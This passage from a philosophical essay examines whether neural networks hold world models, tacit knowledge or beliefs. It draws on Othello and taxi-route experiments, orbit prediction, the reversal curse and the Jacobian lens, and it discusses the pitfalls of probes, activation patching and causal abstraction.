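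Both teams also tested whether the network uses this record of the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. They repeated this on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by just adding the list of numbers for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10.

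This is good evidence of structural representation. The network's processing is sensitive to the recorded position, and its success depends on the record matching the real position, which determines which moves are legal. The record can be wrong, and when researchers make it wrong, the network outputs moves that fit the altered board. Boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach provide especially strong evidence, because the network cannot have learned the right continuations for them from its training games.

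Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the first one where the complete board could be read. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough late in a game, when few squares are empty. Changing the board recorded in the network still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

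The network's activations record the position in a particular game, while its weights hold the means of working out the position and finding the legal moves in any game. The weights do not represent a board by themselves, but they are a plausible place to look for tacit knowledge of the rules.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the investigation with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and very similar board features across the models. The correspondence is evidently not limited to one small network, though this kind of evidence doesn't show whether the models use these features.

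### Good directions and an incoherent map

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a network tracks anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A test has to use long sequences of moves to show that the program isn't tracking the board.

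They therefore propose two tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different states, the network should accept a continuation that is possible after only one of them when it follows that sequence, and reject it when it follows the other. For the first test, they sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and counted the pair as a failure if the network accepted even one of them after only one of the sequences.

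Their main example uses taxi rides in Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks learned from lists that gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic and a third from random routes. The first network found the shortest route on 97% of new trips.

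The table shows percentage scores for these networks and for two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random games. The probe scores are the share of intersections or squares that the best probe identified correctly. The last column shows the share of the distinguishing continuations that each network recognized.

| Network | Next step legal | Read by probe | Same state: passes the test | Different states: continuations recognized |
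|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | about 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Taxi, varying traffic | about 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Taxi, random routes | about 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 95 | 91 | 0 | 27 |
| Othello, random games | about 100 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

All the taxi networks seem to track their location on the usual tests, shown in the first two columns. On the new tests, the networks trained on shortest routes do badly. The one trained on random routes can tell different places apart, but half the time it treats the same corner differently depending on how the taxi got there. It passes the same-state test every time if the researchers check only the next turn, so the disagreements appear further along the route.

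Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Their method used real streets where possible and added new ones only when the directions required them. The map for the network trained on random routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional slips alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to accurate directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

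The problem had practical consequences when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid trips 66% of the time, down from 99% without detours. With a 10% chance, the figure fell to 6%. The network trained on random routes completed nearly all its trips at both rates, and about half of them even when the chance was 75%.

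The networks trained on shortest routes are therefore more like a collection of local rules than a map. They give good directions along familiar kinds of route, but their knowledge of one approach to a corner does not carry over reliably to another. The network trained on random routes has a partial map. It may have several records of the same place, whereas a person with a map would have one, and in this it resembles the speaker with two states for the name "a".

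The Othello network trained on championship games shows how little a successful probe can prove. A probe can read 91% of the squares from the network's activations, yet the network never passes the same-state test. This may be partly because it was trained to predict expert moves. How a position arose could reveal something about the players, which would give the network good reason to predict different moves from the same board. But this does not explain why it makes illegal moves after researchers replace some of its moves with random legal ones. When they replaced 10%, it completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

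Random games contain many positions that no expert would allow, so a network trained on them cannot rely on patterns that hold only in sensible positions. The best evidence that a network represents the complete board therefore comes from artificial training data. Language models are more like the championship network in this respect, because they learn from text that people wrote for a purpose.

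### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

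Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. A few examples should have been enough if the model had been using Newton's law, but its predictions for the remaining forces were poor.

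In a larger version of this experiment, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different formula each time. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which includes one of the masses but not the other mass or the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in every sample when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal rules that vary with the data.

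The training did little to push the network toward Newton's law, though. The simulation left out the pull between planets because they are so light compared with their sun, and without that pull Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict every orbit. The force on a planet also depends on the planet's own mass, which hardly affects its path, so the orbits gave the network almost no information about that mass. Neither point explains a formula that leaves out distance, but they do mean the network could model the paths well without finding the force.

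*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identified a more basic problem. The network received each coordinate as a token for one of 7,000 narrow ranges, rather than as an ordinary number, and each token had its own row of embedding weights. These rows start out random, so the rows for two neighbouring ranges are at first no more alike than those for ranges at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn their order during training.

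Liu and colleagues found that the best linear prediction of a coordinate from the trained network's weights had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter. The structural correspondence here is in the weights themselves, but it is too rough for the network to recover distances reliably, so the network cannot apply a law about distance.

They measured how such a map develops in small networks trained on simple waves. If V is the number of ranges and D the number of training tokens, the map's shortfall from a perfect fit was roughly

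1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of ranges multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by only about 2.2. Dividing space more finely can therefore make the map worse even if the training data grows in proportion.

Liu and colleagues then gave networks the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. With a long record of past positions, the networks predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, as Kepler might have. The researchers report that networks limited to the most recent positions developed representations of Newton's forces instead.

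A short calculation shows why recent positions are enough for Newton's method. If the time step Δt is small, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

Suppose a planet moves around a sun at (0, 0), in units that make the acceleration 1 at a distance of 1. In one time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). There, gravity pulls it towards the sun, so its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives 2 − 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.98 for the next first coordinate and 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 for the second. The point (0.98, 0.20) is on the same circle, though the calculation used no facts about circles.

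This result weakens any claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian mechanics. It gives less support to the claim that they would learn it unaided, because restricting the network to recent positions already builds in something important about how forces work. The original network has at most a partial model of its domain, good enough for paths but not for the forces behind them. A network with a long record and continuous coordinates can have a coherent model of orbits that is Kepler's rather than Newton's. Researchers who look for one theory and don't find it should therefore consider which other theory would have worked as well for the network's task.

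### Boards, legal moves and local rules

In the same 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues returned to Othello to test how networks learn new tasks. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to every board, trained a network further on a few examples and looked at its answers for other lists of moves. If the network represents lists of moves by the boards they produce, it should give the same answer for two lists that lead to the same board.

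Earlier training on Othello did not help the transformer. It scored 0.703 for giving the same answer to the same board and 0.624 for treating different boards differently, while a transformer without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. All the network types in the experiment tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the board, some got squares wrong but still produced boards with exactly the right legal moves.

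A network that distinguished positions only by their legal moves would not have a full model of the board. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied must contain more than that, because their probes could read nearly all 64 squares, and many squares make no difference to the next move. Their interventions also showed that the network uses the recorded board for the task it was trained on, which is what Shea's condition concerns. The later test involves changing the weights to see whether the board helps with a different task. A network can pass the intervention test and fail this one, just as a person might use a street map every day to get to work and never think to estimate distances with it.

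Still, much of the interest in inner models comes from the idea that they are useful for many purposes. People who say a network has a "world model" usually expect it to handle new questions about that world, and the 2025 results count against this expectation for the networks tested.

Vafa and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024, one on Othello and one on mathematical tasks, which found that a network's internal computations resembled "bags of heuristics" more than a coherent model. A heuristic here is a rule that works only in certain situations, such as one that applies to a particular row of squares after a particular move. A network could have both a bag of heuristics and a world model, though people often present them as opposites. Hundreds of narrow rules might together compute the correct position, which later layers then use to find the legal moves. The network's activations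 would represent the board, and an error in them would be an error about the board. But no single mechanism in its weights would handle flipping discs in general. On a strict reading of Davies, such a network would tacitly know hundreds of rules about particular squares without tacitly knowing the general rule for flipping discs.

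## Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Suppose a network meets Davies's conditions for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with a single mechanism producing all its answers about where the tower is. On his account, the network tacitly knows the fact. But philosophers have traditionally held that knowledge requires at least justified true belief, and his conditions don't include truth, justification or belief. Budding adds that knowing the capital of France seems to require the concepts of France and of a capital. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in a stronger sense, because she wants to use it to explain what models do in either case.

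### Truth and luck

Davies's conditions allow a network to tacitly "know" something false. A model that researchers have edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might meet them, but nobody can know that the tower is in Rome, because it is in Paris. A speaker's internal grammar raises a different difficulty. It helps determine what is correct in her own speech, so it is hard to see what could make it false. Chomsky later offered the word "cognize" to readers who objected to saying that speakers know their grammar.

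The requirement of justification is supposed to rule out lucky guesses. Suppose an engineer rolls a die to choose a city for an obscure statue, edits a model to place the statue there, and happens to be right. The model now answers many wordings of the question correctly, but only by luck. Facts learned in training usually have a better origin, since many come from texts by people who were in a position to know. Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. By that standard, training could justify a model's answers about Paris but not its answers about a village that two careless websites mention. Other philosophers require a believer to have reasons. A language model can produce reasons for almost anything, including its mistakes, so its reasons count for little unless they led to the answer.

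*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro et al., 2024) compares five philosophical definitions of knowledge and works out what each would require of a language model. One is justified true belief. Another drops justification but, as the paper applies it, requires the model to accept both a statement and what follows from it. The remaining three treat knowledge as basic, as the product of intellectual virtue, or as whatever allows accurate predictions. A model can meet the predictive definition by performing well, so meeting it shows little about what the model's weights contain. Most of the other definitions involve belief, which tacit knowledge most obviously seems to lack.

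### States that serve a single purpose

In his 1978 paper on subdoxastic states, Stich observes that people can usually become aware of what they believe and report it, and that almost any belief can combine with almost any other to produce a new one. He imagines someone who believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that the rule holds, she will conclude that he is. But if the rule is stored only in the part of her mind that processes language, she will not draw this conclusion, even though she relies on the rule whenever she speaks.

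Evans argued for a similar view in 1981 by comparing a man with a rat. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food has a state whose only effect is to keep it from eating that food. A man who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but he may also warn a friend or feed it to an enemy, depending on what he wants and what else he believes. Evans thought that a speaker's tacit knowledge of what words mean is more like the rat's state, because she uses it only to speak and to understand others.

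He connected this with concepts. Someone who can think that John is bald and that Harry is happy must also be able to think that John is happy, because she has a concept of John and a concept of happiness that she can use in other thoughts. The word speaker's twenty states also combine with each other, but she can use them only to interpret sentences, and not, for example, to decide what to have for dinner. The states can still form a theory in Stich and Nichols's wide sense, which requires neither beliefs nor sentence-like storage.

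The network that does addition modulo 113 is clearly like the rat, because its weights are used only for addition. A language model is harder to classify, since it uses the same weights to write letters, answer quiz questions and plan trips. Experiments can test whether the model can use a fact stored in those weights for all these purposes.

### Facts learned in one direction

Reversing a fact is one of the simplest inferences. If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models make this inference by training GPT-3 further on invented facts, each worded thirty ways, and then asking about them in both directions.

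| Order in training | Correct in the same direction | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Adding facts about other people in both orders didn't help. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers couldn't check how often each order had appeared in its training data.

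*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, every whale is a mammal, but not every mammal is a whale. But Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit only one person, so a model that had fully learned their facts should have been able to reverse them.

The models could reverse a fact when the original sentence was in the prompt. The fact is then present in the activations, where the model can combine it with other information. After training, the same fact is in the weights, where it helped the models answer questions in only one direction. By Evans's standard, the fact is more like the man's belief when it is in the activations and more like the rat's aversion when it is in the weights.

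However, people have one-way memories too. Someone may know which line of a song follows another but not which line comes before it. This usually counts as poor recall rather than a lack of belief, because once she remembers the line, she can think about it freely. A model given Daphne Barrington's name might likewise recall her film and then reason about it. The reversal failure shows that the fact is not available from every starting point, but not that it remains isolated once recalled.

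The failure also depends on how a model learns. GPT-3 and Llama learn to predict each word from the words before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance by also training models on reversed text that kept names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that predict one word after another.

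A model that can recall a fact in reverse may still not store it as a single item. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to restore hidden words. On invented celebrities, accuracy in reverse rose to 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and to 45.0% for a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. Accuracy fell to 0% if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The models therefore learned the reverse direction only when training required them to produce the name from the description, rather than working it out from the forward direction.

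Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found that the two patterns were far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe given the difference between two patterns could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. The researchers take this as evidence that the models store the two directions as separate entries. But they recorded the activations just before the model answered, and the two questions have different answers, so the patterns might differ even if both came from a shared record. The researchers also acknowledge that a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. If they are right about the separate entries, training made the stored fact usable for a second task without making it generally available.

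### What a model can put into words

Stich's other mark of belief is that people can report it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that a model is in a position to report. They worked at Anthropic and mainly studied one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Leaving out steps that rescale the numbers, the formula is

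scores = W × J × h.

Here h is the list of activations at some layer and W is the table of output weights. J is a table that records how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, at the current and later positions in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. A high score means the activations would tend to make the model output the word in many contexts, even if it never does in this one.

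When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had therefore used an intermediate step that it did not state but could have reported.

Other experiments identified which uses depend on such patterns. In one, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

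| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with an inserted French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently had information about the language in at least two forms, one used for reports and open-ended questions and the other for the routine work of writing Spanish. A similar division appeared when the model had to break lines of text at the right width. The lens showed no numbers while the model was breaking lines, but it did when the researchers asked how long a line was. Swapping those numbers changed the length the model stated but not where it broke its lines.

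These results fit Stich's distinction surprisingly well, since the information that guides the model's line breaks is like a speaker's grammar, while its representation of "spider" behaves more like a thought. The lens picks out representations by whether the model could report them, but the model also used these same representations in flexible reasoning. When the researchers removed the strongest of them throughout a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero, though the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts.

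The experiments also bear on whether models have concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent, as expected if a single element contributed to all these answers. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. If this measures the ability Evans had in mind, the model has it to different degrees for different concepts. The failures may also be due to the lens, which covers only concepts whose name is a single token. For the same reason, the model may be able to report information that does not appear in the lens.

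All these representations are activations, so any lasting beliefs would have to be in the weights. Weights are reasonable candidates for beliefs if they reliably produce an activation that the model can report and use widely whenever it is relevant. The reversal failure shows that "whenever it is relevant" is hard to satisfy, since GPT-3 answered correctly about an invented director only when the question followed the order of the training text.

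### Polanyi, Collins and the talk of experts

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the term "tacit knowledge" famous, meant something different from Davies. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. On Polanyi's account, she relies on the details without attending to them, so that she can attend to the face as a whole. Tacit knowing is therefore something a person does, whereas Davies's tacit knowledge is a causal structure that can exist in a system that attends to nothing. Such knowledge can also be easy to state. Researchers have written down the addition network's method in full, but the network's knowledge is still tacit in Davies's sense because the network itself stores no statement of it.

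The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the body. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has told it to the person who needs it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in its life and talk.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates relational tacit knowledge with an early type of laser. Many scientists who built one from a circuit diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, which kept the connecting wire short enough that the laser could work. Some of them did this without knowing why it mattered, and the reason, which lay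 in the wire's electrical properties, became widely understood only later.

Collins and Thorne take their example of collective tacit knowledge from physicists who study gravitational waves. Collins sent several of them a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard detectors, and they decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style was familiar from a kind of anti-relativity paper that their field had stopped taking seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to other experts, and that language models have no access to these conversations. They admit that a model might learn similar criteria from written sources, and they report no test of whether a model would have dismissed the paper.

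The researchers tested models on a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, two of which contain a goat and one a car. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant can double her chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. If a goat is now worth more than a car, the contestant should keep her box, which has a 2/3 probability of containing a goat. In April 2025, all twenty models recommended switching, and none considered that the survivors might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept considered this possibility.

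Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to become cleverer because people write down more solutions, not because the models reason better. Their test only weakly supports this broad claim. The researchers had just explained the original problem to the human participants, which may have suggested that the apocalypse mattered, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Another of their examples is evidence against the claim. After ChatGPT had learned to handle a version of the problem with glass doors, Collins tried one with ordinary doors and goats that left droppings as they went in. ChatGPT answered it without trouble, which the researchers call a puzzle.

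Their argument about conversation does not depend on the puzzles. A model might meet Davies's conditions for thousands of rules and still lack what physicists learn from each other before anyone writes it down. Such a model would have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense but not in Collins's collective sense.

### Knowing how

Perhaps tacit knowledge seems to fall short of knowledge only because philosophers compare it with knowing that something is so, rather than with knowing how to do something. Gilbert Ryle drew this distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) and argued that skill cannot always depend on consulting a statement first. Consulting a statement is itself something a person can do well or badly, so it would require consulting another statement, and so on without end. On this view, a network could know how to add or how to write grammatical English without having any beliefs about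 numbers or grammar.

Ryle held that a skilled person adapts to new circumstances and corrects mistakes. He denied that a clock keeping good time or a circus seal performing its tricks acts intelligently, even though both perform successfully. By this standard, the taxi network that often failed after forced detours resembles the seal. The network trained on random routes handled detours far better, so there is a stronger case that it knows how to get around Manhattan, even though its map was incoherent.

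Know-how naturally describes what a network has when it adds or writes grammatically. It fits stored facts less well, because a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, is not something anyone does. Treating this fact as knowing how to answer questions about the tower may not help, since a model with a separate memorized answer for every wording might also know how to do that.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction in *Knowing How* (2001). On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and thinks of it in a practical manner that she may be unable to put into words. If they are right, know-how is a kind of knowledge that something is so, and the questions about belief and concepts apply to it too. The addition network has a way of adding. To know how to add, it would also have to represent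 that this is a way to add, and researchers have found nothing in its weights that represents this.

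## What evidence each attribution needs

To find out what a network knows, a researcher can study its outputs, train probes on its activations or intervene on its internals. None of these methods supports every claim. For example, a probe could read most of the board from the Othello network trained on championship games, even though the network had no consistent record of the board. Since 2023, philosophers have proposed explicit criteria for saying that a network represents or believes something, and researchers have found that probes and interventions can give convincing results for the wrong reasons.

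### Information, use and error

Suppose the language model BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what would make such an explanation true. She proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech:

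- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding uses a probe to test whether a network's activations carry information. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs in sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry information about parts of speech. She points out that the activations for one sentence carry no information by themselves, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. The vehicle of representation is therefore the whole pattern of activations the network produces across many inputs.

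To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove it without changing anything else, and both parts are difficult. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so researchers train several probes as stand-ins for those layers, and the intervention has to make all the probes less certain. They also train probes for other properties and check that those probes' predictions hardly change.

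The output then has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Removing information about singular and plural should bring both close to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the change would not show that it had been using that information.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the information instead of removing it. They change BERT's activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, it had probably represented the word as a verb. If probes could not detect parts of speech in BERT's activations, this explanation would fail, because BERT would have had no representation of them that could be wrong.

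*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the misrepresentation criterion because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a chosen task, as Harding does. Even if the criterion is dropped, it is still worth testing whether a change to the network fixes an error, because almost any damage makes the output worse, but a change unrelated to the error is unlikely to fix it.

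Some philosophers hold that a state is a representation because it carries information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes are obviously relevant on such theories. But on Fred Dretske's version, a state can carry the information that a word is a verb only if the word is a verb. If representing were simply carrying information in his sense, errors would be impossible, though Goldstein and Levinstein note that other notions of information allow for error.

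Harding describes her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient for it. The evidence for each criterion comes in degrees, because nobody can train every possible probe or check every other property.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may learn the answers instead of finding them in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label. They might call "cat" a verb and "quickly" a noun wherever the two words occur. The network has had no chance to learn these labels, so if a probe predicts them well, it must have learned them itself. A probe's selectivity is

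selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scored 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity means researchers can't tell what the probe relied on. It doesn't show that the information is missing. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with additional layers, though both were similarly accurate on parts of speech.

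Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a control task gives each word a single label, so "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, though in English it can be either. The best way to do the control task is therefore to memorize a label for each word and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words, which is quite different from working out a part of speech.

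*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that predicted 74.48% of random labels correctly, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. Each label is assigned to a particular word, and activations can usually be used to identify the word the network is processing.

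Other methods try to avoid this problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how short a description of the correct labels can be, given the activations. This measure reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information the activations add to a baseline, such as the word's own embedding. Researchers can also run the same probe on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with Othello, to see how much of the probe's success depends on the network's training.

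### Interventions that open an unused path

Researchers often intervene on only part of a layer. They look for a direction in the layer's activations that seems to carry a certain piece of information, and swap only the activations' position along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that such a swap can change the output by a route the network does not normally use.

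A network with two units can carry information that doesn't affect its output. Suppose the output always equals the activation of the second unit, and the first unit affects nothing. Sentences of type A produce the activations (1, 0), and sentences of type B produce (−1, 0). The first unit's activation differs between the two types, but the output is 0 for both.

Now suppose a researcher copies both activations from a type A sentence into a type B sentence. The activations become (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. If the researcher instead swaps activations only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the output changes. The position along this direction depends on the sum of the two activations, which is 1 for type A and −1 for type B, and the position across it depends on their difference. The type B sentence gets the sum from type A but keeps its own difference of −1, so its activations become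 (0, 1) and the output jumps from 0 to 1. This jump could be mistaken for evidence that the researcher has found where the network uses the sentence's type.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a real language model using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites their finding that patching one direction in a feedforward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion when they patched a hundred directions at once.

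Patching the whole layer is a useful check. If it has little effect, a large effect from patching part of the layer is suspicious, but the mismatch doesn't prove an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching another direction, which Makelov and colleagues had validated, also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place. This may be because other information there pushes the output the other way.

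Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. These effects may well reveal something about what a network could do, or what it does with untested inputs. But a causal common factor, in Davies's sense, has to mediate the network's actual transitions between inputs and outputs. The second unit in the small example mediates none of them until someone intervenes. Edited facts raise a similar doubt, because an edit can override the model's normal route to an answer.

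### Mappings that do the network's work

Researchers sometimes make the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They often support it with causal abstraction, which matches parts of the network to variables in the algorithm and checks whether changing a part has the same effect as changing its matching variable.

For the sentence about the mango, the algorithm might have a variable that records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The giver, Kristi, is second, so the algorithm answers with the first name, "Juana". If the variable's value is replaced with one from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm should answer "Kristi". Researchers make the corresponding swap in the network and count how often its answer matches the algorithm's.

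To make the swap, they need a map that turns the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most researchers use a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
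2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why a match can always be found. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select activations that make the network give that output. The map then carries out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network. Newman made a similar objection to Russell.

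Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real language models from the Pythia family, which ranged from 31 million to 410 million weights. With a complicated map, they matched the algorithm for the mango sentences perfectly to models of every size when the weights were random, although none of these models could do the task. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after full training, although neither had learned the task.

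In another experiment, a small network classified two pairs of items as alike if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared when researchers used complicated maps. Where a variable seems to be located can therefore depend on the map researchers use to look for it.

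A sensible response is to require the map to work for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it did poorly. A map that captured something general about how the network handles givers and receivers should have worked with new names. Ordinary test sentences did not reveal the problem because they reused names from training.

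Researchers can also restrict the map to linear functions. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own ability, whereas a complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Even a linear map sometimes did better than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly.

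A linear map can also miss information that is present in a network, as linear probes for black and white discs did in a network trained on Othello. The best evidence that a network implements an algorithm would be a fairly simple map that works on new cases and fits the trained network, but does not fit the same network with random weights.

### From truth to belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) requires more evidence for attributing a belief to a model than a probe that separates true sentences from false ones. Something inside the model must mark a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and must help determine the model's output. The paper proposes four requirements, which a model can meet to different degrees.

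Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions that the model should be able to answer. This requirement is a starting point, and it allows that models can have false beliefs. Someone interpreting a foreign speaker similarly starts by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, without assuming that she is right about monetary policy.

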